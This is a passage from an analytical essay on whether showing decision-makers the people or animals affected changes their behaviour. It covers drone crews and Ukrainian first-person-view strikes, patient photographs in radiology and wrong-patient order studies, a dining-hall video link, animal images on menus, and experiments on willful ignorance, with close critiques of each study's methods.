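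Critics of drones have long warned of a "PlayStation mentality", in which crews see the people on the screen as blips. Lee rejects this as a description of the crews he met, pointing to their racing hearts and exhaustion. The exhaustion is better evidence, since hearts also race during exciting games. *A Playstation Mentality to Killing*, by Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, warns that assuming drone pilots are less likely to develop mental health problems could stigmatize those who do. The study was exploratory, with 11 interviews.

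Numbing can also develop in people who began with strong feelings. Jake told Lee that he hated having killed people and hated "the fact that I seem to be able to live with it now". This looks like habituation. If it is common, the sight of victims will restrain crew members less as they gain experience. Lee's interviews can't show how common it is, because he didn't measure the same people's reactions over time.

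### First-person-view drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given far more people a close view of their targets. A first-person-view drone is a small, cheap aircraft. Its pilot wears a video headset and either drops a bomb from the drone or flies it into the target. Russia made about two million of these drones in 2025 and Ukraine nearly three million, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A pilot who crashes the drone sees the victim until the video ends at impact and, unless another drone is filming, sees less of the aftermath than a Reaper crew does.

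The institute writes that, in theory, these pilots should be better at telling civilians from soldiers. But in *They are hunting us*, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian operators in Kherson province had systematically attacked civilians, including people on foot and ambulance crews. Almost 150 civilians had died by the time it reported in May 2025. The commission geolocated more than 120 videos of attacks and concluded that the operators "could clearly see the victims" and intended to hit them.

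The institute collected Ukrainian officials' reports of 117 first-person-view drone strikes on civilian targets along the whole front between August and December 2025. The sample is incomplete, with only one strike from Kherson, where there were many more. Ukraine has at least as many of these drones as Russia, yet 95 percent of the civilian harm from drone strikes in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory. Differences in how many civilians live near each side of the front, and in who can investigate there, may explain some of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that orders and military culture determine what pilots do with a clear view.

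The videos then become entertainment. One Russian blogger with more than 50,000 subscribers posted footage of a drone dropping a munition on a civilian, called the victim a "pig" and boasted about how long the person took to die. Bandura's account of moral disengagement includes this kind of dehumanizing, which happens here even though people can see the victim clearly. A display that draws attention to victims can only remind people of moral standards they already hold, so it can't replace standards that their army has abandoned.

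Little is known about what the work does to the pilots, and most of it comes from journalists. Ukrainian combat pilots who spoke to the Kyiv Post for *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* had high morale, but they were elite pilots talking to a friendly newspaper during a war. In the BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them*, a pilot named Pavlo described hearing the whine of a drone and knowing that "you are being hunted". Because these pilots work near the front, researchers would find it hard to separate distress at killing from fear of being killed.

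### The cost to the person watching

A display that works by distressing its user needs to prevent enough harm to others to outweigh the harm to the user. Nobody has shown how much harm drone video prevents, but it has clearly harmed some crew members. Tom, the sensor operator who saw the toddler, had nightmares and began to avoid birthday parties and cookouts. Norrholm and colleagues also describe Jane, who reviewed recordings of drone missions for safety investigations and developed PTSD without ever flying one. "I just watched videos," she told her therapist. Her distress could not have restrained anyone, because the strikes she watched were already over.

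Crews may have good reason to be affected by what they see. A mission intelligence coordinator called Jamie took part in an attack on a Taliban vehicle full of explosives. The attack also killed civilians, and Jamie watched for hours as people removed the bodies. "You never forget," Jamie told Lee. "You never want to forget." Jamie seems to think remembering is owed to the dead, and a system that hid the bodies to protect Jamie would have prevented it.

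Designers could still treat the time before a strike differently from the time after it. Before a strike, a close view of everyone in the blast area can save a life, so there is a strong reason to show it even if it upsets the crew. After a strike, somebody has to look for dead civilians, or the military will repeat its mistakes, but it doesn't have to be the crew that fired, and if it is, they don't have to look for hours. Giving the task to another team would expose more people like Jane, however, and might create a moral buffer by shielding the crew from the results of its decision. A simulator experiment could test for such a buffer by randomly assigning crews to see either the aftermath or only a written report of it, and then comparing how much risk to bystanders each group accepts on its next mission.

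Limits on length of service would help regardless of which design is better. Lee asked crew members' partners how long anyone should do the job without a long break, and they most consistently answered two and a half to three years, but some crew members had been doing it for six or seven.

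## Patients' photographs beside scans and medical records

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, also look at people they may never meet. They see them as gray slices of liver and lung, sometimes on a computer far from the scanner. Unlike drone crews, they want to help these people, so the harms to prevent are careless readings and mix-ups between patients. A photograph in the patient's file is a cheap victim-salient display that might reduce both. Turner's team in Jerusalem showed radiologists patients' photographs, hoping to make them more thorough. Other researchers showed photographs to clinicians ordering drugs and tests, who might then notice that they had opened the wrong record.

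### The Jerusalem study

Yehonatan Turner was a radiology resident at Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem. According to *Patient photos personalize imaging exams, affect radiologists’ approach to reading* (Ma, 2008), he had noticed that he took a different attitude to ultrasound patients, whom he could see, than to patients who had a computed tomography (CT) scan.

In *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) studied the addition of patients' photographs to a hospital's CT scans. In January 2008, 267 patients agreed to be photographed before their scan, and the photograph appeared automatically when a radiologist opened the file. Fifteen radiologists read the scans and filled in a questionnaire. All 15 said they felt more empathy after seeing the photographs, and all recommended using them routinely. They also thought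 the photographs made them more meticulous without taking up more time.

Three months later, the researchers picked 30 of the scans that contained incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a kidney cyst in someone scanned for back pain. They showed these scans to the same radiologists again, without the photographs. In 80 percent of the cases, the radiologists did not report the incidental findings the second time.

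*Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives larger numbers than the abstract, with 318 photographed patients and 81 re-read scans. The loss is again about 80 percent. According to an editor's note, researchers keep updating their data until the meeting, which may explain the difference. The press release also counts findings, while the abstract counts cases, and these counts differ if a scan has several findings.

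### Why the 80 percent figure is weak

Turner and Hadas-Halpern re-tested scans on which radiologists had already reported incidental findings. Many such findings are so minor that a radiologist may mention them one day and leave them out the next. Suppose a radiologist mentions a minor finding with probability *p* at each reading, with or without a photograph. Because the sample contains only findings that the radiologist mentioned the first time, a share 1 − *p* of them will disappear at the second reading. If *p* is 0.2, 80 percent will disappear, which matches the study's famous result even though the photograph had no effect.

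This is regression to the mean again. It probably doesn't explain the whole 80 percent, because 0.2 is a low probability of being mentioned, and some findings are more likely to be mentioned than others. Suppose half of all findings are conspicuous and radiologists mention them 90 percent of the time, but mention the other half only 10 percent of the time. Most findings mentioned at the first reading will then be conspicuous, so only 18 percent of those mentioned will disappear at the second. Without an estimate of *p*, we can't tell how much of the loss was due to removing the photograph.

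Turner also ran a better comparison, which received less attention. According to AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008), he randomly assigned 96 scans to three groups, leaving out cancer and emergency patients. Radiologists read each scan twice, three months apart.

| Group | Scans | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph first | 32 | With photograph, 55.25 words | Without, 49.13 words |
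| Photograph second | 38 | Without photograph, 42.42 words | With, 62.03 words |
| Control | 26 | Without photograph | Without photograph |

Reports were longer with the photograph whether it came with the first reading or the second, so boredom at the second reading can't explain the difference. Comparing the two orders also separates the photograph's effect from that of rereading a scan. If the two effects are additive, the photograph lengthened a report by about 13 words and the second reading by about 7. Reports without a photograph averaged about 46 words, so the photograph made them a little over a quarter longer.

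Radiologists also noted an average of 4.01 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.74 without one. This drop of about a third is a fairer measure than the 80 percent figure because it includes findings that appeared only in the reading without a photograph. The 80 percent figure counts only the findings that were lost.

The figures for recommendations are harder to interpret. AuntMinnie reports "averages" of 10 recommendations with the photograph and 3 without in the first group, and 7 and 1 in the second. A 55-word report could hardly contain ten recommendations, so these are probably totals for each group. If so, radiologists made 17 recommendations when they read the 70 scans with photographs and 4 when they read the same scans without them.

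The control group addresses only part of the objection about selection. Ma reports that it "showed no consistent patterns" in report length, incidental findings, summaries or recommendations. Radiologists therefore don't seem to have become generally less thorough the second time, although 26 scans are too few to rule out a modest change. But if radiologists dropped eight findings at the second reading and added eight others, the average would stay the same, while someone who followed only the original findings would see only the losses. The researchers could have estimated 1 − *p* by counting how many incidental findings from the first reading of the control scans disappeared at the second, but the 2008 accounts of the study don't include that count.

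The radiologists could also see whether a photograph was there. If they guessed what Turner hoped to find, some may have written more for that reason.

Even if the photographs caused the longer reports, empathy may not be the reason. Turner and Hadas-Halpern mention that the pictures revealed suffering and physical signs of disease, which is medical information. An experiment could separate the effect of empathy from that of information by attaching the face of a stranger of the same age and sex to old scans of patients who have already been treated. If reports grew just as much with the stranger's face, the cause would be motivation, since the picture would contain no true information about the patient's illness.

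### Whether patients benefit from longer reports

None of Turner's four measures shows whether an extra finding was correct or mattered. A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging points out that most people have some cyst, benign tumor or odd bit of anatomy that they would never hear about unless it turned up on a scan. Proving one harmless can take several more scans and sometimes a biopsy. A radiologist who reports more of these findings may catch an early cancer, but may also expose healthy people to radiation, expense and worry.

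A much larger study found that radiologists recommended more imaging less often when the patient's electronic record contained a photograph. In *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging*, Guenette and colleagues (2024) examined 60,543 reports on head and neck scans from one American health system. For 18.2 percent of the reports, the record contained a photograph when the radiologist signed the report. The odds of a recommendation for more imaging were 15 percent lower for these reports (odds ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Radiologists recommended more imaging in 7.5 percent of all reports, so the difference comes to roughly one fewer recommendation per 100 reports.

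This doesn't necessarily contradict the Jerusalem result. AuntMinnie describes the recommendations in Turner's study as recommendations for treatment, while Guenette and colleagues counted only those for further imaging. A radiologist who reads a scan more carefully might report more findings and settle more doubts without another scan.

However, Guenette and colleagues did not assign the photographs at random. People with a photograph on file may have visited the hospital more often, and so have older scans to compare. An old scan often shows that a lump has been there for years, which makes another scan unnecessary. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, medical complexity and neighborhood deprivation, but these may not account for how many earlier scans a patient had.

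Guenette and colleagues suspect that the photograph personalizes the encounter, which is not necessarily good for the patient. Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?* quotes their warning that it may make the decision "more subject to personal feelings". Sympathy might lead a radiologist to spare someone a needless scan, or to hope for the best and skip a necessary one. The study did not track patients' outcomes, so it can't show which was more common.

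### What radiologists look at

*Impact of Patient Photographs on Radiologists' Visual Search of Chest Radiographs* (2016) tracked the eyes of ten radiologists as they checked the position of medical tubes and lines on 21 chest X-rays, with and without a photograph of the patient. With the photograph, they looked at it about four times per X-ray, for just under 4 seconds in total. They spent 25.7 seconds on the X-ray itself, compared with 30.8 without the photograph, so the whole task took no longer.

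The shorter reading time could mean that radiologists overlooked something, or that the photograph helped them answer their question faster. Krupinski (2019), in *Impact of patient photos on detection accuracy, decision confidence, and eye-tracking parameters*, also measured accuracy. Six radiologists looked for tubes and lines on 37 X-rays of the chest or abdomen. With photographs, they were more accurate and more confident in detecting tubes that run through the nose or mouth to the stomach, and they less often reported a central line (a catheter in a large vein) that wasn't there. This time, the task took longer with photographs, by an average of about 3 seconds when the photograph was large.

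Both improvements come from information in the photographs. A feeding tube taped to someone's nose is obvious in a photograph but can be hard to see on an X-ray. The radiologists in the 2016 experiment wanted the photographs to include the neck and chest, where many tubes and lines enter the body. Their enthusiasm was moderate, at 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas approval in Jerusalem was unanimous.

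At Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs*, mounted small cameras on portable X-ray machines. Pressing the X-ray trigger also takes a picture. The pictures have helped radiologists in ways that have little to do with faces:

- They show which toe has the ulcer when a doctor wants to know whether a diabetic's foot bone is infected.
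- They show whether the patient was lying down or upright, which affects where free air in the abdomen collects.
- They show that a patient no longer has a feeding tube, so nobody needs to phone the ward to ask why it is missing from the X-ray.

The photographs were originally meant to catch X-rays filed under the wrong patient. In one case, a resident was comparing a woman's abdominal X-ray with one taken six days earlier. The photograph beside the new X-ray showed an African American woman, and the one beside the earlier X-ray showed a white woman with a gastric band. The radiologist who read the earlier X-ray had not looked at its photograph, which users had to scroll to find. A technologist recognized the floor of the hospital room in the picture and took the picture to that ward, where a nurse identified the patient.

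In three earlier laboratory experiments, the same group added photographs to X-rays and planted simulated mix-ups. Detection of the mix-ups rose from 12.5 to 64 percent in one experiment, from 0 to 94.4 percent in another and from 31 to 77 percent in the third. These effects are large, but participants in an experiment may be more alert to mix-ups than radiologists late in a shift. Three members of the group list an affiliation with the company Camerad Technologies, so independent replication would be valuable.

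Real mix-ups in radiology are rare. Tridandapani and colleagues cite a search at a large academic hospital that found at least 67 mix-ups in 1.7 million examinations, or about one in 25,000. Using cameras, they found two in fewer than 8,000. Two cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that hospitals without photographs may miss most of their mix-ups. *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions*, a later account of the same kind of system, reports that technologists used the photographs to correct some misfiled X-rays themselves, which saved radiologists the work.

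### Orders for the wrong patient

Clinicians also mix up patients when they order drugs and tests on a computer. An order entered in the wrong patient's record is called a wrong-patient order. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newborn recorded as "MC [male child] Jane Doe". A clinician mistook the baby for his mother and ordered psychiatric drugs for him. Interruptions cause many of these errors. For example, a doctor opens a second record to answer a colleague's question, goes back to thinking about the first patient, and types that patient's order into the second record, which is still on the screen.

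The retract-and-reorder measure finds such errors automatically by counting orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and re-enters for another patient within the next ten. If a doctor orders a blood thinner for one patient at 9:00, cancels it at 9:04 and orders it for the patient in the next bed at 9:05, the software counts one event. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers check such measures. A program searches the hospital's records every half hour, and an interviewer then phones the clinician while they still remember what happened.

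Such interviews confirmed that 76 percent of the events were wrong-patient orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. The measure found more than 5,000 wrong-patient orders in one year at a large medical center, or 58 per 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested that an average hospital had nine a year.

Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, used the measure to test photographs in the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In July 2018 the hospital began a campaign to photograph patients at registration. It put up posters in the waiting area and bought six handheld devices with accessories for less than $1,600. The photographs appeared in a banner on the patient's electronic record, where clinicians could see them without clicking.

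Clinicians placed 2,558,746 orders over two years, 23.3 percent of them with a photograph on the screen. There were 186 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders without a photograph and 133 with one, an odds ratio of 0.72 (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.89). That is about one fewer event for every 1,900 orders. Among all 27.6 million orders in the hospital, the effect was somewhat smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.77.

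The sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, perhaps because staff are reluctant to take pictures in an emergency. Clinicians also made fewer wrong-patient errors with very sick patients, possibly because they paid these patients more attention. Together, these differences would make photographs look less useful than they are. When the researchers adjusted for them and for other differences, the odds ratio fell to 0.57.

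Salmasian and colleagues also point out that the overall error rate began to fall once the campaign started, but the decline seems too small to be strong support. The share of orders with a photograph grew by about 2.2 percentage points a month during the campaign. If a photograph prevents 53 events per 100,000 orders, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month. The published decline is 0.189, about a sixth of that, unless there is a mistake in the units.

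The measure counts only errors that clinicians notice and correct, and Salmasian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what share of wrong-patient orders it detects. It probably underestimates the benefit of photographs. A face in the banner can stop a doctor before the order goes through, which lowers the count. But it can also help a doctor notice a mistake just afterwards that would otherwise have reached the patient, which raises the count even though the patient is safer.

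In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (2024), Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues found a similar effect in three children's hospitals in the southeastern United States. They counted order sessions (all the orders a clinician places for one patient at one time) rather than single orders, because a clinician in the wrong record will get every order in the session wrong. There were 944 retract-and-reorder events in 3.4 million sessions, and the adjusted odds of one were 40 percent lower when the child's record had a photograph.

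The overall rate at these hospitals fell by 24 percent after the full launch, from 31.9 to 24.3 events per 100,000 sessions. Photographs probably don't explain the whole drop, because only 16.7 percent of sessions in the study had one. Even if all of those sessions came after the launch, they would make up about a third of the later sessions, and a 40 percent reduction in that third would lower the overall rate by only about 13 percent. Something else was probably improving at the same time, although chance may account for part of the rest of the drop.

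A trial led by Jason Adelman, the Columbia University physician who developed the retract-and-reorder measure, removes many of these doubts. A copy of the trial's registry entry at Syfrah (2018) lists 10,426 participants and sites at Columbia, Weill Cornell and Johns Hopkins. The trial randomly assigned clinicians to see no photograph, a photograph in the banner, a photograph in a pop-up that asked them to verify the patient's identity, or both. Because two doctors could order for the same patient while only one saw the photograph, differences between patients with and without photographs can't explain the result.

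Showing the patient's photograph in a banner, in a pop-up or in both significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The banner did as well as the pop-up. Using both was slightly better than the banner alone, but the difference was not significant, and Adelman thinks adding the pop-up is probably not worth the extra interruptions. AHRQ doesn't report how large the reductions were, so the observational studies are the best guide to their size.

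This result is useful to designers because it separates the effect of showing the person who could be harmed from the effect of adding a confirmation step. Hospitals can also reduce wrong-patient orders by making clinicians retype the patient's details, but that takes time on every order, whereas a photograph in the banner adds almost no work for the clinician.

### Identification without sympathy

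The best-supported benefit of patients' photographs is a reduction in wrong-patient orders, probably because the photographs show doctors whose record is open, not because they make doctors care more. A doctor who prescribes for the wrong patient usually cares about the intended patient and believes that patient's record is open. More concern would not correct this belief unless it made the doctor double-check, but seeing an unexpected face can correct it at once. Weatherford and colleagues describe a simulated clinic in which participants recognized wrong-patient errors sooner when records included photographs. Salmasian gives a similar explanation in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Research Briefs*, saying that clinicians who have cared for a patient will "quickly recognize that face".

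Wrong-patient orders also fell in a study of newborns that didn't use photographs. Hospitals used to give babies temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson", which are easy to confuse. In a 50-bed intensive care unit, Adelman and colleagues replaced these with names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". According to Columbia University, the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent. This before-and-after study is weaker evidence than a trial, but the reduction is about as large as those in Boston and the children's hospitals, which suggests that better identification alone could produce an effect of that size.

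Adelman's trial did not compare the photograph with an equally clear label, such as the patient's age and bed number in large type, so it can't rule out some extra contribution from sympathy. A trial with young babies would help to settle this. Photographs of babies should work very well if the effect comes from sympathy, but less well than photographs of adults if it comes from identification, because babies look more alike. The children's hospitals did not photograph patients under six months old, so their study couldn't test this.

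Photographs may still be worth having for how they make patients and staff feel. In *Using Photographs to Bring Dignity to Patients and Help Clinicians Find Meaning*, a participant chose a picture of a patient giving a thumbs-up because it showed his optimism. One patient said he was no longer "just the guy laying in a bed". An identification photograph serves a different purpose and has to show what the patient looks like now. A cheerful portrait from before the illness might cause a mistake if the clinician can't recognize the patient from it.

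### Bias and privacy

The radiologist in Diagnostic Imaging worries that photographs will make scans less impartial. A photograph may suggest a patient's skin color, religion or social class, which a CT scan doesn't directly reveal, so radiologists might take more care over some patients than others. Guenette and colleagues found no clear sign that the photograph's effect depended on race (odds ratio for the interaction 0.99). But the confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.46, so the effect could still differ considerably by race in either direction. Photographs also show patients' weight and clothing, which could be other sources of bias.

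Removing everything that could cause bias would probably make the photograph less useful. Skin color, for example, was one of the differences that could alert the Emory resident to the wrong woman's X-ray. A radiology department could show the face when the file opens, so the radiologist can check the patient's identity, and hide it during the reading. Where tubes or wounds matter, the software could crop out the face and keep the relevant part of the body on the screen. Hiding the face would lose any extra care it inspires, but the evidence for that benefit is much weaker than the evidence that photographs help identify patients.

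Hospitals may also photograph some groups of patients less often than others. In the study of children's hospitals, Black patients had 11 percent lower odds of having a photograph than white patients, and Hispanic patients had 23 percent lower odds than non-Hispanic patients. Children in intensive care had less than half the odds of children in the comparison group, although wrong-patient orders were about twice as likely in intensive care. Rzewnicki and colleagues suggest that staff find it easier to take pictures at outpatient visits. If so, hospitals that rely on those visits for photographs will give their sickest patients the least protection.

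The updated federal safety guide that Weatherford and colleagues describe now strongly recommends collecting photographs at registration and displaying them in several places in the record. Since 2022, American hospitals in a Medicare incentive program have had to check themselves against the guide every year. As a result, many more patients may soon be photographed.

Rzewnicki and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients very rarely refused to be photographed because of privacy concerns. The radiologist in Diagnostic Imaging points out that some patients may still dislike having a permanent picture of themselves bruised and in a hospital gown. Emory did not ask for separate permission because its general consent form for treatment already covered photographs. A patient who signs that form on the way to an emergency scan may not realize that they are also agreeing to a photograph.

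American privacy law treats a photograph of a patient's face as an identifier, like a name or record number. Katarzyna Macura, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins, told AuntMinnie that a face attached to a scan could identify the patient if researchers later use the scan. Emory stores its photographs as a separate series of images within each examination, which should make it easier to remove them before sharing the X-rays.

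## Showing workers and buyers who is affected

Patients' photographs reduced wrong-patient orders mostly because doctors could see whose record was open. A cook at a grill or a customer choosing lunch has little need for that kind of help, so if seeing the people or animals affected changes what they do, it is more likely because they care more. Researchers can also count what cooks and customers do, but can rarely do so for drone crews.

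### Cooks who could see their diners

In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) installed a silent video link in a university dining hall where a wall hid the kitchen from the people ordering grilled food. One iPad faced the cooks and another stood where diners placed their orders. Over two weeks, they switched the video in each direction on or off. They asked 328 diners to rate their satisfaction with the food from 1 to 7, and an assistant in the kitchen timed 589 items.

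| Who could see whom | Satisfaction | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4.68 | 100% (baseline) |
| Only diners saw cooks | 4.87 | 95.0% |
| Only cooks saw diners | 5.15 | 115.7% |
| Both sides | 5.49 | 86.8% |

When only the cooks could see the diners, the diners' satisfaction was 10 percent above the baseline. Nothing had changed from the diners' point of view, so the food itself had probably improved. Satisfaction was highest, at 17.3 percent above the baseline, when both sides could see each other. But in the analysis, only the cooks' view had a clear effect on satisfaction, so it is uncertain how much the diners' view of the kitchen added.

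Speed followed a different pattern. Cooks who could see diners without being seen took longer, possibly because they were taking more care. When cooks and diners could see each other, cooks were faster than at baseline, dealt with orders more conscientiously as they arrived and overcooked less. Seeing the queue can't explain this by itself, because the cooks had the same view when they slowed down. In the published version (2017), Buell and colleagues report larger gains, with quality 22.2 percent higher and times 19.2 percent shorter. These figures come from their "fully specified models", which presumably adjust for more differences between the conditions.

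The conditions changed by day and by crew rather than with each order, and the researchers took measurements on only six days, so one crew's good day could account for some of the difference. Nobody knows whether the cooks would still have noticed the screen after a year.

One cook said that diners who see the work "appreciate it, and I appreciate that". To test this explanation, Buell and colleagues showed 231 people a video of a sandwich counter from the cook's side. Those who saw the customer felt more appreciated and said they would work harder. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 268 people, those who saw the customer's face also felt more appreciated, but the difference in intended effort was no longer significant.

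If appreciation is the cause, the cooks had a reason to look at the screen, because it was pleasant to see the people they were helping. Someone buying a pork chop doesn't have that reason to look at the pig, which was harmed rather than helped.

### Putting the animal back on the menu

Many people like meat but dislike hurting animals. In *Meat eaters by dissociation* (2016), the psychologists Kunst and Hohle tested whether people cope with this conflict by mentally separating meat from the animal. Participants felt less empathy for a roast pig when its head was missing. In another experiment, which the University of Oslo describes, people were less willing to eat lamb chops when an advertisement for them also showed a living lamb. A menu that said "cow" and "pig" instead of "beef" and "pork" also made people less willing to eat meat, but according to Faunalytics' *Meat Eaters By Dissociation*,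 it made them only marginally more likely to choose a vegetarian dish. FORRT's replication database entry, *Meat eaters by dissociation*, lists one successful replication, which also measured willingness.

*Public Perceptions of Calf Disbudding Techniques Used on Texas Farms* reports a survey in which people saw pictures of calves having their horn buds removed. The average score for buying beef fell from 4.14 before the pictures to 2.92 at the last assessment. These scores are based on what people said about their own buying, and it is easy to say you would eat less meat without doing it.

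Real sales changed much less. For *Seeing Animals, Choosing Plants*, Murray, Meleady and Hodson put photographs of living animals beside the meat dishes on a British university cafeteria's menus in spring 2025, such as a pig next to the pork gyros and a cow next to the beef bolognese. The photographs were plain, with no farm or slaughterhouse in the background. Vegetarian dishes made up 15.2 percent of 1,721 main meals in the baseline period and 17.9 percent of 1,953 when the menus had photographs. The odds ratio was 1.22 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), or roughly one extra vegetarian meal in every 37 main meals.

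This is better evidence than a questionnaire because customers paid for the meals, but it is still a before-and-after comparison over a few days. The researchers matched the dishes in the two periods, but the same menus fell on different weekdays, and menu mix-ups forced them to drop two days from each period. The cafeteria was also busier in the second period, so it sold more meat meals in total (1,603, up from 1,459) even as their share fell. If the extra customers were more inclined to eat vegetarian meals, the share could have fallen without the photographs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may wear off as customers get used to the pictures.

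In a 2025 experiment by Schiller and colleagues, participants shopped in a simulated online grocery store. They selected less meat when packages showed the animal alone or in poor conditions, but they did not pay for the food or receive it. A randomized trial of such packages in a real shop would be the obvious next step.

A picture of an animal doesn't always put buyers off. According to *The Impact of Advertising Image Types on Consumer Purchasing Behavior*, some pork packages from CP Foods and Shuanghui show only the pig. The companies presumably expect this to sell pork. Murray and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that pictures of animals have less effect in cultures where people more often see unprocessed meat.

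### Choosing not to look

Customers have to read a menu to order from it, but most information about harm is easier to avoid, and many people do avoid it. *Willful Ignorance* (Lusk, 2017) summarizes a survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma in which about a third chose to look at a blank screen instead of a picture of how farmers house pregnant pigs. One of their motives was to avoid guilt.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the standard experiment on this behavior. One participant, the chooser, picks option A or B, which sets the pay for both the chooser and an anonymous partner. A coin flip has already decided which of two games they are playing.

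| Game | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Chooser $6, partner $1 | Chooser $5, partner $5 |
| Shared interests | Chooser $6, partner $5 | Chooser $5, partner $1 |

The chooser always earns a dollar more from A. In one version of the experiment, choosers knew that they were in the conflicting game, and 74 percent gave up the dollar so that their partner would get $5. In the other version, the screen hid the partner's pay until the chooser clicked a button. The click was free, but about half didn't click. Among those in the conflicting game, only 37 percent gave up the dollar, and everyone who hadn't clicked took the $6.

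Not looking makes a good excuse because a chooser who doesn't know which game it is gives the partner $3 on average with either option, since $1 and $5 are equally likely. Taking the extra dollar then seems to cost the partner nothing. But the chooser harms the partner by not clicking, before picking A or B, because a chooser who looks can give the partner $5 in both games at an average cost of 50 cents.

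*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested whether people avoid learning a partner's pay merely because they are lazy or impatient. Instead of clicking to reveal the pay, choosers had to open one of two folders, labeled to show whether it would reveal the pay or not, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. Even so, 53 percent chose not to know, and fair choices fell from 78 to 22 percent in the game where the players' interests conflicted. The experiment had only 54 participants, half of them choosers, so these percentages are rough.

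*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, gives a better estimate. It found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. When participants could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, reports the two rates as 39 percent and 55 percent.

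Vu and Leib also found that people who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who got it automatically. If people skipped the information only because they were confused or lazy, the two groups should have behaved alike. Optional information therefore reaches people who are already more altruistic than average.

Momsen and Ohndorf (2020), in *When do people exploit moral wiggle room?*, simulated a market for greener products and found that people avoided information only when the price difference was small and the difference in benefits to others was large. In that situation, someone who knew the facts would have found the selfish choice hard to defend.

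The best test outside a game is Epperson and Gerster's *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (2026). An earlier version in Epperson's dissertation explains the method. Students in Bonn and Mannheim could watch a five-minute virtual-reality video about pigs in intensive farming or rewatch a tour of the German central bank. They made this choice at 11 different prices, from being paid 8 euros to watch the pigs to giving up 8 euros to do so. The researchers then drew one price at random and carried out the student's choice at that price. Chance therefore partly decided who saw the pigs, so the researchers could compare students who had been equally keen or reluctant to watch, some of whom saw the video and some of whom didn't.

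About 30 percent preferred the central bank video even when the pig video was free. Those who watched the pig video were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose a meat dish when offered a canteen voucher. They also bought less meat in the canteens, by 6 to 9 percentage points, according to the students' payment card records. But in the earlier analysis, this effect was no longer detectable after about a week.

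The published study finds that the students who preferred to avoid the video responded to it particularly strongly, though their response vanished within two weeks. An optional display would miss these students, who are the ones it could influence most. (The experiment says less about the most determined avoiders, since a student who would have turned down even 8 euros never saw the pigs.)

### Optional, shown by default or unavoidable

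A supermarket website could put a photograph of a pig farm behind a link, show it with a button to close it, or fix it beside the "buy" button. The link is the weakest of the three because, like the button in the Dana experiment, it lets people avoid the information by doing nothing. Showing the photograph by default should reach people who would not click a link, and Larson and Capra expected people to be more generous if they had to act to avoid the information. People determined to avoid the photograph will still close it, but that is harder to excuse because they know what they are closing.

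Keeping the photograph on the page reaches more people but doesn't guarantee that they'll notice it. In Buell's experiment, only 18.3 percent of the diners noticed the iPads, although one stood where they ordered.

Critics can object that an unavoidable display is manipulative, because people who order pork already know that it comes from a pig, so a photograph of one works by making them uncomfortable. A defender could answer that a tidy plastic tray also influences buyers, by keeping the animal out of mind. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the tray is neutral, but it doesn't justify every picture. The video in Epperson and Gerster's experiment came from an animal rights organization and had a narrator speaking as a pig. The researchers checked that the scenes were consistent with German welfare rules, so the footage was relevant to what the students ate, but some of the effect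 may have come from the narration. Murray's plain photographs are easier to defend, and so would be a line of text stating how much floor space each pig had.

Unavoidable displays also make some users feel bad without doing any good. A diner who has thought about farming and still wants the pork has to feel bad at every lunch, and so does one who can't eat the only vegetarian dish. Epperson and Gerster's prices can help measure this harm. If a student would give up 5 euros to avoid a video, forcing them to watch it does them about 5 euros' worth of harm, which the designer should weigh against the good it does the pigs. Employees have even less choice than customers, who can go elsewhere. The cook in the dining hall seemed to like being visible, but Buell and colleagues cite research suggesting that disrespectful customers can demotivate staff.

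An unavoidable display is easiest to justify when the decision is rare and could seriously harm someone else. Users then feel the discomfort only occasionally and have less chance to get used to the picture. An everyday choice such as lunch is a poor candidate. Vu and Leib suggest putting less moral pressure on people, because the threat to their self-image is part of why they look away. They also suggest making the vegetarian dish the default, which doesn't require anyone to look at a picture.

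### One face or a count

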